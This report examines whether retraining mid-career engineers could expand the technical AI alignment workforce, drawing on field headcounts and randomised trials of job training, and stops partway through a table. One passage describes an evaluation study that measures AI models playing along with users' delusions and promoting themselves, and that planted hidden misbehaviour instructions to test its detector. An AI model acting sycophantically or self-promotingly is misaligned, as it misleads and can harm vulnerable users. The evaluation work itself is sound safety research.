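# Can mid-career retraining scale the technical alignment workforce?

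## What does it mean to retrain an engineer as an alignment researcher?

Technical alignment research, also called technical AI safety research, is work on making AI systems behave as intended and checking that they do. Alignment researchers work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, in university groups and in small non-profits. The field is young, and some of its employers cannot find enough experienced people. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a non-profit that tests what new AI models can do, told Business Insider in 2026 that METR could raise the money to grow many times over but was limited by the supply of people. METR had 35 staff and advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview.

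One proposed remedy is retraining, meaning organised instruction or supervised practice that moves an adult into a different occupation. The candidates are people in mid-career (roughly eight or more years into another line of work), such as software engineers, physicists and statisticians. Alignment jobs differ a good deal, so how much retraining they would need depends on which job they want.

### The work itself

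*AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a spectrum of work from theoretical to empirical. Theorists prove theorems and reason about how future systems might behave. Empirical researchers run experiments on existing models, which takes a lot of programming. Theory has fewer openings, so an engineer who changes career will usually do empirical work.

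A typical empirical project is an evaluation, a test of how often a model does some specified thing. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, built several with a tool that they released on Anthropic's alignment blog. One tested for "delusional sycophancy", in which a model plays along with a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs, such as having a telepathic link with a pet, and makes them worse. The researchers wrote a definition of the behaviour and supplied two real examples. A language model then worked out what the definition covered, invented scenarios likely to bring the behaviour out, and played the user in five-turn conversations with the model under test. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. The team ran three sets of 100 conversations on each of 16 models and reported the share that scored 7 or more.

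That share is only informative if the judge grades accurately, so the team spent a good part of the project on checks. They scored 40 transcripts by hand, across a range of behaviours, and compared their scores with those of several candidate judges. The best candidate's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human ones, and the runner-up's 0.75. The team also gave models secret instructions to behave oddly in ten ways, and the tool could tell these models from ordinary ones in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. In a separate test of whether models favour themselves when judging, the ranking of the models shifted when the team changed how much reasoning the evaluating model did. Four evaluations of this kind took a few days to conceive, refine and generate.

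An experienced software engineer would recognise much of this work, including the configuration files, the parallel runs and the debugging of whatever broke overnight. They would be less familiar with deciding that this behaviour is worth testing, writing a definition that a judge can apply, and trying to disprove a clean-looking result before trusting it. Researchers call the first of these skills "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile questions and experiments without being told.

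Ten researchers described their days in *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of interviews from about 2022. On days of empirical work, Alex Turner spent about six hours coding, one reading and one or two talking with people. William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings three days a week, and the company tried to keep the other two free of them. Ethan Perez divided a project into about a month of reading and talking to settle on an idea, one to six months of implementation and experiments, and about another month for the final runs and the paper. The coding hours are most likely to be out of date. In late 2025 MATS, the field's largest research training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and some teams at the leading AI companies reported that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years as AI agents took over writing whole features.

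### Five jobs

A research engineer designs and runs experiments and builds the software for them. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, advertised in *Research Engineer* (2026) for someone to run experiments on large language models, build tools to train and evaluate them at scale, and turn the results into publishable research.

A researcher on an existing agenda does many of the same things but has more say in choosing the next experiment. In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people in the field for MATS. They named this type the "iterator", a strong experimenter who gets results quickly and uses each one to choose the next step. Almost all the iterators they knew of had proved themselves in another field first, often as fast, productive engineers in industry or academia.

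Agenda-setters decide what a whole team should work on. Yams and colleagues called them "connectors" because they link theory about AI risk to experiments that someone can run today. They judged connectors nearly impossible to hire from outside, since the best training for reasoning about AI safety is to spend a long time doing it. According to 80,000 Hours, the vast majority of research leads have a doctorate. Few organisations wanted more connectors in 2024, but by the end of 2025 most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected connectors to become more valuable within two years.

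A research manager keeps other people's projects moving. At MATS, managers talk regularly with fellows and their mentors, help with planning, and notice when someone is stuck but hasn't said so. Fellows there estimated that research management let them get 18% more done. If they are right, a manager with about six fellows adds roughly one extra fellow's output (6 × 0.18 ≈ 1.1). Daniel Filan, a senior research manager at MATS, considers the fellows' estimates plausible but not obviously right. The job requires technical knowledge and often an advanced degree, though not necessarily in AI. Filan's colleague Jeffrey Heninger came from fusion research.

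Finally, an engineer at an AI company may put safety methods into the models that customers use. The difficulty is to reduce one fault, such as harmful answers, without making the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS found that this work demands senior software engineering skills that people acquire over years in industry, and that nobody can study it properly from outside the companies. OpenAI advertises a similar job, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*. The person hired would turn real incidents into training data and tests, then work with other teams to get the fixes into large-scale training. The pay is $380,000 to $500,000, and applicants need no earlier experience in safety. Some teams combine this work with research. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team that both publishes results and builds promising techniques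 into deployed models.

The production job is the closest in skills to what an experienced software engineer already does, but it is hard to get from outside because the companies prefer to fill such posts from their own engineering staff. OpenAI's advertisement shows that this preference is not absolute, but OpenAI asks for strength in machine learning, research engineering or quantitative research, which many good software engineers lack. For most people outside the labs, the nearest job is therefore research engineer. 80,000 Hours advises strong software engineers that they could apply for empirical research engineering roles now, even without a background in machine learning. Google DeepMind's safety team once suggested, as a rough test, that someone who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours and shared the team's interests was probably worth interviewing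 as a research engineer. Working on an existing research agenda is further from what a software engineer already does, and setting an agenda is much further.

### How many people do this work

The usual headcount comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), which puts the technical field at about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs, in which two half-time workers count as one) in 2022 and about 600 in 2025. That is growth of about 26% a year. McAleese also fitted a curve to the whole period from 2010 to 2025, which gives growth of 21% a year.

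Both rates are uncertain. The fitted curve is based on the assumption that every organisation has had its present headcount since the year it was founded, so Google DeepMind enters the data in 2010 with 30 safety researchers. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought it had at most 30 people then, compared with roughly 50 in the data, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Inflated early figures make growth look slower than it was. The 26% rate is probably too high, because the 2025 list includes organisations that McAleese had missed in 2022.

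McAleese listed 70 organisations, 67 of them still active in 2025 with a total of 604 FTEs. McAleese estimated each organisation's headcount after looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published work, and the post describes these estimates as intuitive guesses. The largest were 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 for Anthropic and 31 for METR. The method misses people who do safety research part of the time or in places not known for it. It also counts some people who mainly support research, such as MATS staff, who account for 20 of the 604. A commenter noticed that McAleese had always revised past years' figures upwards and suggested that the current figure might be 50 to 100% too low, which would mean 900 to 1,200 people in 2025.

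Olson (2026), in the Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, later made a rough estimate of safety staff at the big companies only. *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, gives the figure as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. McAleese counted 85 at the first three, and xAI's team of two or three people explains little of the difference. The gap is widest at OpenAI, where Olson's estimate is about 200 and McAleese's is 15. Hiring over a few months is unlikely to account for that. McAleese tried to include only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). The summary doesn't define a safety role, so Olson's figure may also include policy staff and people who police misuse.

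These figures are uncertain, but they give a rough sense of scale. A field of 600 that grows by 26% in a year gains about 156 people, net of departures. A retraining effort could therefore matter without producing thousands of researchers, since another 150 a year who would not otherwise have joined would roughly double that growth.

### The route in

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory for people outside the usual academic and company pipelines, sets out the common path as it stood in November 2026. A newcomer can start with an introductory course from BlueDot, a training organisation. Next comes a skills bootcamp such as ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs for four to five weeks in London and assumes Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. After that comes a fellowship, a funded period of research under a mentor.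 MATS offers 12 weeks full-time, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months, and Anthropic runs the Anthropic Fellows Program. The last step is a job. Nobody has to take every step, and an engineer who already builds machine learning systems may skip the early ones. In its advice to applicants MATS lists industry professionals, up to senior researchers and technical leads, among the people it takes, and it recommends bootcamps such as ARENA as preparation.

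### What a training course causes

Suppose 100 engineers take a retraining course, and a year after it ends 60 of them work in the new field. Some of those 60 would have changed careers anyway, so the course can't be credited with all 60 changes. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same 100 engineers without the course. Nobody can observe it, so researchers have to estimate it.

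The cleanest way to measure a retraining course's effect is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the 100 places. The winners and losers then differ only by chance. If 60 of the 100 winners and 45 of the 100 losers find work in the field, the course caused 15 moves. At $10,000 a place, the course costs about $17,000 for each graduate working in the field, but about $67,000 for each person it added.

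Without a lottery, an evaluator might compare the graduates with engineers who never applied. If only 10 in 100 of those engineers change field, the course appears to have caused 50 moves, but 35 of them are due to selection bias, the error that arises when people who enter a programme would have done better or worse than others even without it. Here the applicants were keener and better prepared from the start. In a course for people who have just lost their jobs, selection bias could easily make the course look less effective than it is.

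A quasi-experiment uses a rule, a cut-off or an accident in place of the lottery. If the course admits everyone who scores 70 or more on an entrance test, applicants who score 69 and 71 are nearly alike, so comparing them approximates a lottery. The result applies to people near the cut-off and may not hold for the strongest applicants.

An engineer who earns $10,000 a month and studies full-time for six months gives up $60,000 in pay and half a year of time to look for other jobs, which is known as the lock-in effect. If the course raises later pay by an average of $12,000 a year, participants need five years to make up the lost pay, so a study that stops after one year will make the course look harmful. A student with no salary loses far less by taking the same course.

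Few fellows would be idle without a fellowship. Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has argued that they should be compared with junior researchers who apply for funding and move to a research hub in the hope of finding a mentor. The alternatives are different for a 40-year-old engineer, who could stay in a well-paid job or apply directly to a lab.

Whether retraining can scale the alignment workforce therefore depends on four questions. Can experienced people learn the work, including the judgement about which experiments to run? Does training cause people to move into alignment, or do programmes mostly enrol those who would have moved anyway? Can programmes find and recognise good candidates? And can the field absorb them, given how few mentors it has? Even if a course taught 1,000 engineers well and none of them would have moved without it, it could add only as many researchers as the field had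 jobs and supervisors for.

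## What do randomised trials show about training adults for better occupations?

The best evidence that training can move adults into new occupations comes from outside AI, mostly from American programmes for people on low wages. The programmes with the best results do sectoral training: they prepare people for specific occupations in one industry, screen applicants, and work closely with employers in that industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomised evaluations of eight such programmes, with 6,465 participants in all. Most participants had no college degree, and most were out of work when they applied.

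In each evaluation, a lottery decided which of the applicants who had passed the screening got a place. The researchers compared all the winners, including those who dropped out or never turned up, with all the losers. People who drop out tend to differ from people who finish, so leaving them out would bring back the selection bias that the lottery removed. But because the results average over finishers and dropouts, they probably understate what a course does for someone who completes it.

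People who won a training place by lottery usually earned less than those who didn't while the training lasted, and more afterwards. In WorkAdvance, a trial of one programme model at four sites in New York City, Tulsa and Ohio, winners earned 14% more in the second year after the lottery. In an earlier study of three programmes, the gain was 29%. Year Up, which gives people aged 18 to 24 six months of classes and then a six-month internship, raised second-year earnings by 39%. Project Quest in San Antonio took longer to raise earnings because it supported people through one to three years of community college, mainly for jobs in health care. Its participants earned slightly less than the control group for two years, and their gain only became statistically clear in the fourth year.

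These gains lasted longer than those from most earlier training programmes. At the latest follow-up available to Katz and colleagues, the gains ranged from 12% for WorkAdvance in its sixth year to 34% for Year Up in its fifth. Project Quest's gain was 15% after eleven years. By comparison, trials of three other American programmes for young people (Job Corps, YouthBuild and New York City's Young Adult Internship Program) found gains below 10% after three or four years.

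### Where the extra earnings came from

Earnings can rise because people work more or because they find better-paid work. Katz and colleagues used the WorkAdvance data to separate these two causes. Over the second and third years, winners earned $1,965 a year more than the control average of $14,636, a gain of 13%, but they had earnings in only 5% more quarters. For those additional quarters to explain the whole gain, winners would have had to earn about 2.7 times as much in each one as the control group earned in a typical quarter of work, which is hard to believe.

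The researchers also asked participants what work they did, matched the answers to standard occupation codes, and looked up what Americans in each occupation earned on average. Winners were in occupations that paid $4,789 (19%) more a year. A small part of this difference reflects employment, because the researchers counted anyone who hadn't worked since the lottery as zero. But winners were also more likely to have found work in the industry they had trained for. In the control group 21% had done so, and the figure for winners was 24 percentage points higher. By the fifth and sixth years, winners were no more likely than the control group to have a job, yet they earned more.

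For alignment, the 24 points matter more than the 13%. A software engineer who moves to a safety non-profit may well take a pay cut, and a funder would mainly want to know how many people entered the field because of the programme.

### Per Scholas, from application to job

Per Scholas, a non-profit in the Bronx, trains people for computer-support jobs. It took part in two trials, and in one of them, WorkAdvance, it produced the largest gains of the four sites.

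WorkAdvance accepted only people whose family income was below twice the federal poverty line, and anyone with a job had to earn less than $15 an hour. Per Scholas also required a high school diploma or its equivalent. Applicants had to attend interviews and preliminary sessions, which probably filtered out the less motivated. Staff looked for people who could finish the course, but turned away applicants qualified enough to find computer work easily on their own.

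According to *Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* (Tessler, Bangser and colleagues, 2014), only one in five applicants across the four WorkAdvance sites was eligible and qualified. Screening removed the rest before the lottery. The share who qualified at Per Scholas may have differed from this average.

Between June 2011 and June 2013, 690 people who passed the screening entered the lottery at Per Scholas. Their average age was 31, 87% were men, and 87% were unemployed. The winners took career-readiness classes and then 15 weeks of technical training towards A+ and Network+, two industry certificates in computer repair and networking. Local employers helped shape the curriculum. Staff coached participants for interviews, introduced them to employers and stayed in touch after they started work to help them find their next job. About 78% of the winners completed the training within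 18 months. At the two-year survey, 54% of winners had a relevant credential, against 8% of losers.

Most of the losers did not get into information technology on their own. *Encouraging Evidence on a Sector-Focused Advancement Strategy* (Hendra, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) gives the two-year results from MDRC, the non-profit research organisation that ran the trial. The current or most recent job was in information technology for 61% of winners, compared with 20% of losers. The most common jobs were in user support and network administration. In the second year, winners earned an average of $18,217, 26% more than the losers' $14,471.

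The gain lasted for most of a decade. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), published by a philanthropy that paid for the long follow-ups, reports that winners earned 15% more in the eighth year ($41,039 against $35,573). In the ninth and tenth years the difference shrank to 6% and 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. Losers may have caught up, but incomes also spread out as people get older, which makes a real difference harder to detect. Over the ten years winners earned about $42,000 more, while the programme cost about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars. It moved an additional 41 people in every 100 into information technology, so it spent roughly $20,000 for each additional person working there. Year Up's gain has lasted better so far. In a 2026 update, Arnold Ventures put it at 30%, or $8,251, in the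 seventh year.

The earlier Per Scholas trial, with 443 people, shows how much a before-and-after comparison can overstate a programme's effect. Participants had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before they applied. Two years later, those offered training were earning $19,343, a rise of $8,510. But the control group's earnings had also risen, by $3,847 to $14,680, so the programme's effect was the remaining $4,663, or 32%. People often apply for training at a low point, and 74% of these applicants were unemployed, so many would have recovered without the programme.

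The same problem affects the figures that training providers publish about their graduates. Pursuit, another New York organisation that trains adults for technology jobs, has publicised that its fellows' pay rose from about $18,000 to $85,000 a year. The training may have caused much of that rise, but the two numbers alone can't show how much.

### Programmes that did less

Per Scholas was the exception within WorkAdvance. All four sites followed the same model, and Hendra and colleagues found very different results.

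| Site | Training for | Latest job in that sector (winners / losers) | Second-year earnings (winners / losers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per Scholas, Bronx | Information technology | 61% / 20% | $18,217 / $14,471 |
| Madison Strategies Group, Tulsa | Transport and manufacturing | 65% / 48% | $16,641 / $14,804 |
| Towards Employment, Ohio | Health care and manufacturing | 50% / 34% | $13,223 / $11,602 |
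| St. Nicks Alliance, Brooklyn | Environmental clean-up | 32% / 20% | $14,420 / $14,229 |

The gains in Tulsa and Ohio were 12% and 14%, but with samples of about 700 each, there was only weak evidence that they weren't due to chance. St. Nicks had essentially no effect on earnings. Without Per Scholas, the average gain across the sites would have been less than half as large. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* reports that by the seventh year, no site other than Per Scholas had a statistically significant effect on average earnings.

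Even Per Scholas did less well in the second half of its trial. Among people who entered up to September 2012, the programme group earned $4,967 more than the control group in their second year. Among those who entered later, the difference was $1,343 and could have been chance. Hendra and colleagues suggest that an improved local economy helped the control group find work, but they aren't sure.

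In later trials, three American programmes that gave people six to eight months of training for health care jobs produced no detectable gain in earnings within three years. A fourth, at Pima Community College in Arizona, greatly increased the number of people with health care qualifications but had not raised earnings by the third year. Its courses were longer, so any gains may come late, as they did at Project Quest. However, a programme for manufacturing workers in Illinois raised second-year earnings by 28%.

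General training programmes have a weaker record than the best sectoral ones. A nationally representative randomised trial evaluated the employment services and training that the US government funded under the Workforce Investment Act for adults, including workers who had lost their jobs. Katz and colleagues judge that the earnings gains were smaller than the 15% or more achieved by Project Quest, Per Scholas and the programmes in the earlier sectoral study. Alignment retraining modelled on the average public programme is therefore likely to achieve less than retraining modelled on Per Scholas.

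### Why some programmes worked

One reason a programme can fail in a trial is that losers are free to train elsewhere, and the trial measures only the difference between what winners and losers receive. In the three health care programmes with no effect, winners got little more training than losers, whereas few losers at Per Scholas obtained an equivalent course. An AI safety fellowship could have the same problem if most of the applicants it rejected went to a rival fellowship. A trial would then find a small effect even if both fellowships taught well.

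Researchers agree less about why results differed across the WorkAdvance sites. Hendra and colleagues think the most important factor was how many people a site moved into its chosen industry, since jobs there were generally better than the jobs participants found elsewhere. Katz and colleagues give more weight to how well the industry pays. They point out that St. Nicks moved some people into pest control and environmental clean-up, but those industries paid about as much as the ones where its other participants worked. Moving someone into information technology or finance, as other programmes aimed to do, could raise their pay more.

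Experience with employers may also have mattered. Per Scholas had run technology courses since 1998 and had long-standing contacts with the firms that hired its graduates. St. Nicks had offered environmental training for a decade, but demand for the work collapsed early in the trial and staff struggled to respond. The sites in Tulsa and Ohio had no comparable track record and took more than a year to get some parts of the model running.

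Results from those two sites also tentatively suggest that the technical training matters and that job placement alone does little. At first, both sites tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before giving them any training. They largely dropped this approach in late 2012. People who entered before the change gained almost nothing, whereas later entrants earned 27% more than the control group in their second year in Tulsa and 22% more in Ohio. But the staff were also getting better at their work, and the trial did not randomly assign participants to the two approaches. Katz and colleagues found that the difference between early and late entrants was only marginally significant in Tulsa and not significant in Ohio.

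The effect of screening is even harder to assess, because all the successful programmes screened heavily and none of the trials admitted some people without screening. Screening can't explain the difference between the treatment and control groups, since both had passed the same tests, but it does limit whom the results apply to. The WorkAdvance results cover only the roughly one in five applicants who qualified, and the rest might have gained more, less or nothing.

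Trials have firmly established that some sectoral programmes raise earnings, but the reason is much less certain. The four sites differed in industry, city, staff and participants, so almost any explanation will fit the pattern of results. Per Scholas comes closest to a replicated success, but both of its trials took place in the Bronx. A trial at its sites outside New York was still running in late 2025.

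None of these trials shows whether graduates took jobs that other people would otherwise have had. Katz and colleagues expect this displacement to be modest where employers are short of workers. They cite a French experiment with job-search help for young people, which found that participants displaced other job seekers in weak labour markets but not in tight ones. In a field as small as alignment, displacement could cancel a course's benefit to the field. For example, a lottery might show that a course caused 15 people to get alignment jobs. If employers had a fixed number of posts and would otherwise have hired 15 equally good outsiders, the course helped its graduates without adding anyone to the field.

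### Getting into technology work

The sectoral trials mostly concern people with little money and few qualifications, and computer-support trainees are very different from mid-career engineers. The participants in two Polish trials were more similar. *Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) reports both trials, which were run with Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women into technology jobs. The applicants worked outside technology or had no job, but had some technical skill. On average they had seven or more years of work experience, and about half were over 30.

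One programme matched each woman with a senior woman in the technology sector, who met her weekly for four months. Mentors introduced their mentees to hiring managers, advised them on recruitment and sometimes reviewed their code. Each of 151 mentors named the two applicants she most wanted to work with, and a lottery chose one of them. Because the same mentor had picked both applicants in each pair, differences in mentors' preferences can't explain the result.

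The other programme was much cheaper, at about $15 per participant. It set six assignments, one every two weeks, in either interface design or React, a tool for building websites. People from the industry wrote the assignments and gave feedback. By the end, participants had a finished project to show employers, such as the design for a mobile app. The researchers developed this course after managers at twelve Polish technology firms told them female applicants seemed to lack practical experience. A lottery gave places to 200 of the 425 applicants, and the rest formed the control group.

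A year later, research assistants who didn't know who had won looked up the participants on LinkedIn. They found that 61% of the mentored women had found a technology job, against 46% of their control group. For the portfolio course, the figures were 38% and 27%. The effects were therefore 15 and 11 percentage points, but the samples are small, and the standard errors imply 95% confidence intervals of about 4 to 26 points for mentoring and 2 to 21 for the portfolio course. If these estimates are right, the portfolio course cost around $130 for each additional woman in a technology job. Mentoring is harder to expand because it needs senior volunteers.

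The effects on getting any new job were smaller, at 8 and 7 percentage points, and could have been due to chance. About half of mentoring's effect came from women who would otherwise have taken jobs outside technology. That still counts as success for a programme meant to move people into a particular field.

The mentoring trial also measured selection bias directly, because the researchers followed 468 eligible applicants whom no mentor had picked. After about 13 months, 52% of the mentored women had technology jobs, compared with 43% of the women whom a mentor had picked but the lottery had refused, and 19% of the applicants whom no mentor had picked. These monthly figures leave out women who listed only the year of a new job, so they are lower than the ones above. The programme added 9 points, and the mentors' choice of candidates accounted for the other 24 points of the gap between the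 mentored women and the applicants no mentor had picked. A study that compared only those two groups would have credited the programme with all 33 points.

Mentors with management experience picked women with weaker prospects. Among their picks who lost the lottery, 38% found technology jobs, compared with 55% for the other mentors. But mentoring by the managers raised the chance of a technology job by 26 percentage points, while mentoring by the others had no measurable effect. The managers may have chosen candidates with more to gain, or they may have had better contacts. The lottery didn't assign mentors, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a programme that admits only the strongest applicants may give many of its places to people who would have succeeded without it.

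### Jobs and skills

The Polish results show effects on getting a job, but not that participants became better programmers or designers. Dare IT required applicants for mentoring to already have junior-level technical skills. Applicants to the portfolio course had to certify that they were advanced users of React or the design tool Figma, and 22% of those who won a place never submitted an assignment. Mentoring added about 53 LinkedIn connections per woman, a 23% increase, while the portfolio course had no detectable effect on connections. Both programmes seem to have helped women get credit for skills they mostly had before they applied.

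*Coding Bootcamps for Female Digital Employment*, by Aramburu, Goicoechea and Mobarak, reports a trial in Buenos Aires and Bogotá that treated skills and employment as separate outcomes. It studied an intensive part-time coding course for women that had more applicants than places. A random subset of applicants got a place and a scholarship that covered most of the fee. The trial found that the course had increased participants' coding skills shortly after it ended, which is too early to show whether the women built careers in technology.

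Some engineers who want to enter alignment can already run good experiments but don't know anyone who hires for this work. A few introductions might be enough for them, and the mentoring trial suggests that this kind of help can work. Others write excellent software but still need practice in research, and none of these trials tested whether a course can teach people to do research.

Which Polish programme helped depended heavily on work experience. For women with less than five years of experience, Athey and Palikot estimate that the portfolio course raised the chance of a technology job by 28 percentage points, while mentoring had no effect. For women with more than five years, the portfolio course had no measurable effect and mentoring raised the chance by 20 points. Their explanation is that newcomers need something to show employers, whereas experienced women already have a record but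 lack contacts in the new field. The evidence that experience matters is stronger for the portfolio course than for mentoring, where the difference between the two groups is only marginally significant. If the pattern holds for engineers, someone with fifteen years of experience would gain more from a few months of regular contact with a researcher who is hiring than from another sample project.

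## What happens when experienced workers are retrained for a new occupation?

Experienced workers have more to lose from changing occupation than most people in the sectoral trials did. Employers pay them partly for their knowledge of one firm or industry, much of which is worth little elsewhere. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) reviews what happens to Americans who lose long-held jobs. Blue-collar workers who lost a job after one year found new ones at nearly the same pay, but those with 20 years in the job typically took a pay cut of 20 to 40%. White-collar workers lost about half as much. Manufacturing workers who moved to another sector lost twice as much as those who stayed in manufacturing.

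Retraining has to make up for this loss, and a cheap course is unlikely to do so. Using the usual return on schooling of about 7% a year, Jacobson and colleagues estimated that raising someone's pay by $5,000 a year takes an investment of around $70,000, including tuition and lost earnings. The public programmes they reviewed typically spent $1,300 to $3,000 per person.

Few randomized trials have tested retraining on people with long work histories. In one, run in Texas in 1984 and 1985, the program raised men's earnings by about 8% and women's by 34%. Roughly half of the participants were aged 35 to 54, but 62% of the men and half of the women received only job-search help. The best evidence on substantial training for experienced workers comes from quasi-experiments.

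### Which courses paid off

*Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2002) followed about 97,000 people in Washington State who had held a job for at least three years and lost it between 1990 and 1994. About 16,000 of them then completed courses at a community college, a public two-year college that teaches trades as well as academic subjects. These students were 36 or 37 years old on average, and about half had been to college before. They typically completed two-thirds of a year of study.

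No lottery decided who enrolled, so the researchers compared each student's earnings after college with an estimate based on that student's earlier earnings and the earnings of similar workers who didn't enrol. This removes the effect of any difference between people that stays constant or changes at a steady rate. For example, if someone's pay had been slipping for years before the layoff, the method assumes that it would have kept slipping.

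The researchers also compared students who completed many courses with students who completed few. A student's first credit seemed to raise earnings many times more than any later credit. A few weeks of class can't plausibly have that effect. More likely, the people who enrolled were already heading for better jobs than those who didn't. They therefore excluded the jump in earnings that came with enrolling and counted only the gain from each additional credit.

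By this measure, a year of courses raised long-run earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical courses raised men's earnings by 14% and women's by 29%. Technical courses here included mathematics, science, health care, trades such as air-conditioner repair, and software development. Other courses, including business, sales, social science and the humanities, had little or no effect.

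Students chose their own courses, so the technical students may have differed from the others in ways that the method missed. The researchers tested a later version of their model by checking whether college appeared to raise earnings before people enrolled, which it could not have done. The results suggested some remaining bias, which they argued was as likely to understate the gains as to overstate them. The contrast between subjects is encouraging for alignment courses, which are technical. However, the technical average covers nursing and air-conditioner repair as well as programming, so it reveals little about any one of them.

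### Losses first, gains later

Studies of retraining need long follow-ups because of the lock-in effect. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) followed workers for ten years after they lost their jobs. It covers Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers laid off because of imports or because production has moved abroad. The programme pays for up to three years of training and extends workers' unemployment benefits while they train.

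When a plant closes, its workers, their union or the company can petition the Department of Labor for this help. A supervisor assigns the case to an investigator, who decides whether trade caused the layoffs. Some investigators approve more cases than others, so two groups of workers from the same industry can have different chances of getting help, depending on which investigator handles their case. Hyman used these differences in place of a lottery, with data on about 300,000 workers.

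Retrained workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings during the training. Ten years later, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who hadn't retrained. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. In areas with high unemployment, retraining also made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another local labour market.

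An earlier evaluation of the same programme compared participants with similar unemployed people who hadn't taken part. It followed them for only four years and found mostly disappointing results. Many participants spent two or three of those years in training and then looked for work during a severe recession, so the study had little chance of finding a benefit.

Hyman quotes David Card and colleagues' review of 97 job training evaluations, which found the same delay across many programmes. The programmes tended to help in the medium term, but "in the short term they often appear ineffective". In Washington State, earnings also stayed low for a while after students left college, and the estimated long-run gain was substantially larger once the researchers allowed for this.

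In Hyman's study, retrained workers' advantage in annual earnings had disappeared by the tenth year. Hyman's explanation is that short vocational courses taught skills that soon went out of date. The advantage faded only in states where training was short, and the occupations trainees most often aimed for between 2001 and 2007 included computer operator and transcribing-machine operator.

That explanation is plausible, but the gains from short training don't always fade. The Washington students completed less than a year of study on average. *Should We Teach Old Dogs New Tricks?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2003) found no sign that the gains of those aged 35 and over were shrinking by 2000. The two results may differ because the courses differed or because Hyman's comparison is more convincing. The Washington sample also included only people who had worked fairly steadily in the state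 throughout the study.

An alignment course that teaches this year's software tools could go out of date even faster than a course for transcribing-machine operators. Training in designing experiments and checking their results should stay useful longer, but none of these studies tested that.

### What people would have done otherwise

The largest gains went to people with very poor alternatives. *Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2023) studied Danish manual workers after accidents at work permanently reduced what they could earn. Some went back to college and moved into less physical jobs.

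The researchers used Danish admission rules to compare injured workers who had direct entry to a degree with similar injured workers who didn't. A carpenter's vocational qualification gives direct entry to a bachelor's degree in construction architecture. A landscape gardener's gives no entry to any degree, so an injured gardener would first have to complete three years of high school.

The evidence suggests that access to degrees caused the difference, rather than an existing advantage of carpenters over gardeners. The two groups had similar school grades and family backgrounds, and they earned similar amounts if they never had an accident. They also did equally well after minor injuries. Workers over 55, who almost never return to college, fared about the same after serious injuries whether or not they had direct entry.

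Direct entry raised the share of injured workers who pursued a degree by about 10 percentage points over ten years. It also raised the whole group's average earnings by about 10% of their pre-accident level. If direct entry helped only the additional students, their average gain must have been about 100% of their old pay (10% ÷ 0.10).

About 80% of the workers who retrained found jobs, and those with jobs earned 25% more than before their accidents. Average earnings across everyone who retrained therefore equaled their old pay (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Humlum and colleagues estimate that without the degree, these people would have earned nothing and relied entirely on disability benefits.

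The study also found that the same people would have gained little by retraining before they were hurt. An uninjured worker who took the degree would have had a lifetime income only 0.7% higher, because the better pay later barely made up for the years in college, and the government would have lost money. Retraining had a very large effect only on people who could no longer do their old jobs.

The degrees took three to four years and built on what people already knew. Humlum said in the American Economic Association's *Rebuilding careers* (2025) that no craft workers in the data had taken up programming. The new occupation also had to be one that people could do with their injury. Nursing assistants could enter nursing degrees directly, but hospital nursing is also physically demanding, and access to the degree did not improve their employment after an accident.

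Even the successful workers started near the bottom of their new occupations. An experienced carpenter who becomes a construction architect, for example, starts as a junior architect. At the average pay for their new jobs, the workers would have earned 77% more than before the accident, but they earned only 25% more.

### Age and payback

Older workers are much less likely to retrain. In the Danish study, roughly 30% of injured workers in their 20s and 30s went back to college, compared with 7% of those in their 40s and almost nobody over 50. Enrolment also fell steadily with age in Washington State.

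Workers aged 35 and over who enrolled in community college gained about as much as younger students. They were 43 or 44 on average, and a year of community college raised earnings by 7 or 8% for men and about 10% for women. This doesn't show that older people in general learn as well as younger ones, because older workers have fewer years in which to recover the cost, so those who expect a small gain tend not to enrol. Jacobson and colleagues expected this to make the average gain larger among older students than among younger ones, and were surprised that it didn't.

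A simple example shows how much age matters. Suppose that two people, aged 30 and 50, each earn $50,000 and give up a full year's pay to retrain. Afterwards the younger one works for another 35 years and the older one for another 15. Training raises pay by 10%, or $5,000 a year, and the gain is permanent. Money that arrives later is worth less today, so the example discounts it by 2% a year. The present value of the gain over N years is then:

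$5,000 × (1 − 1.02^−N) ÷ 0.02

| | Aged 30 | Aged 50 |
|---|---|---|
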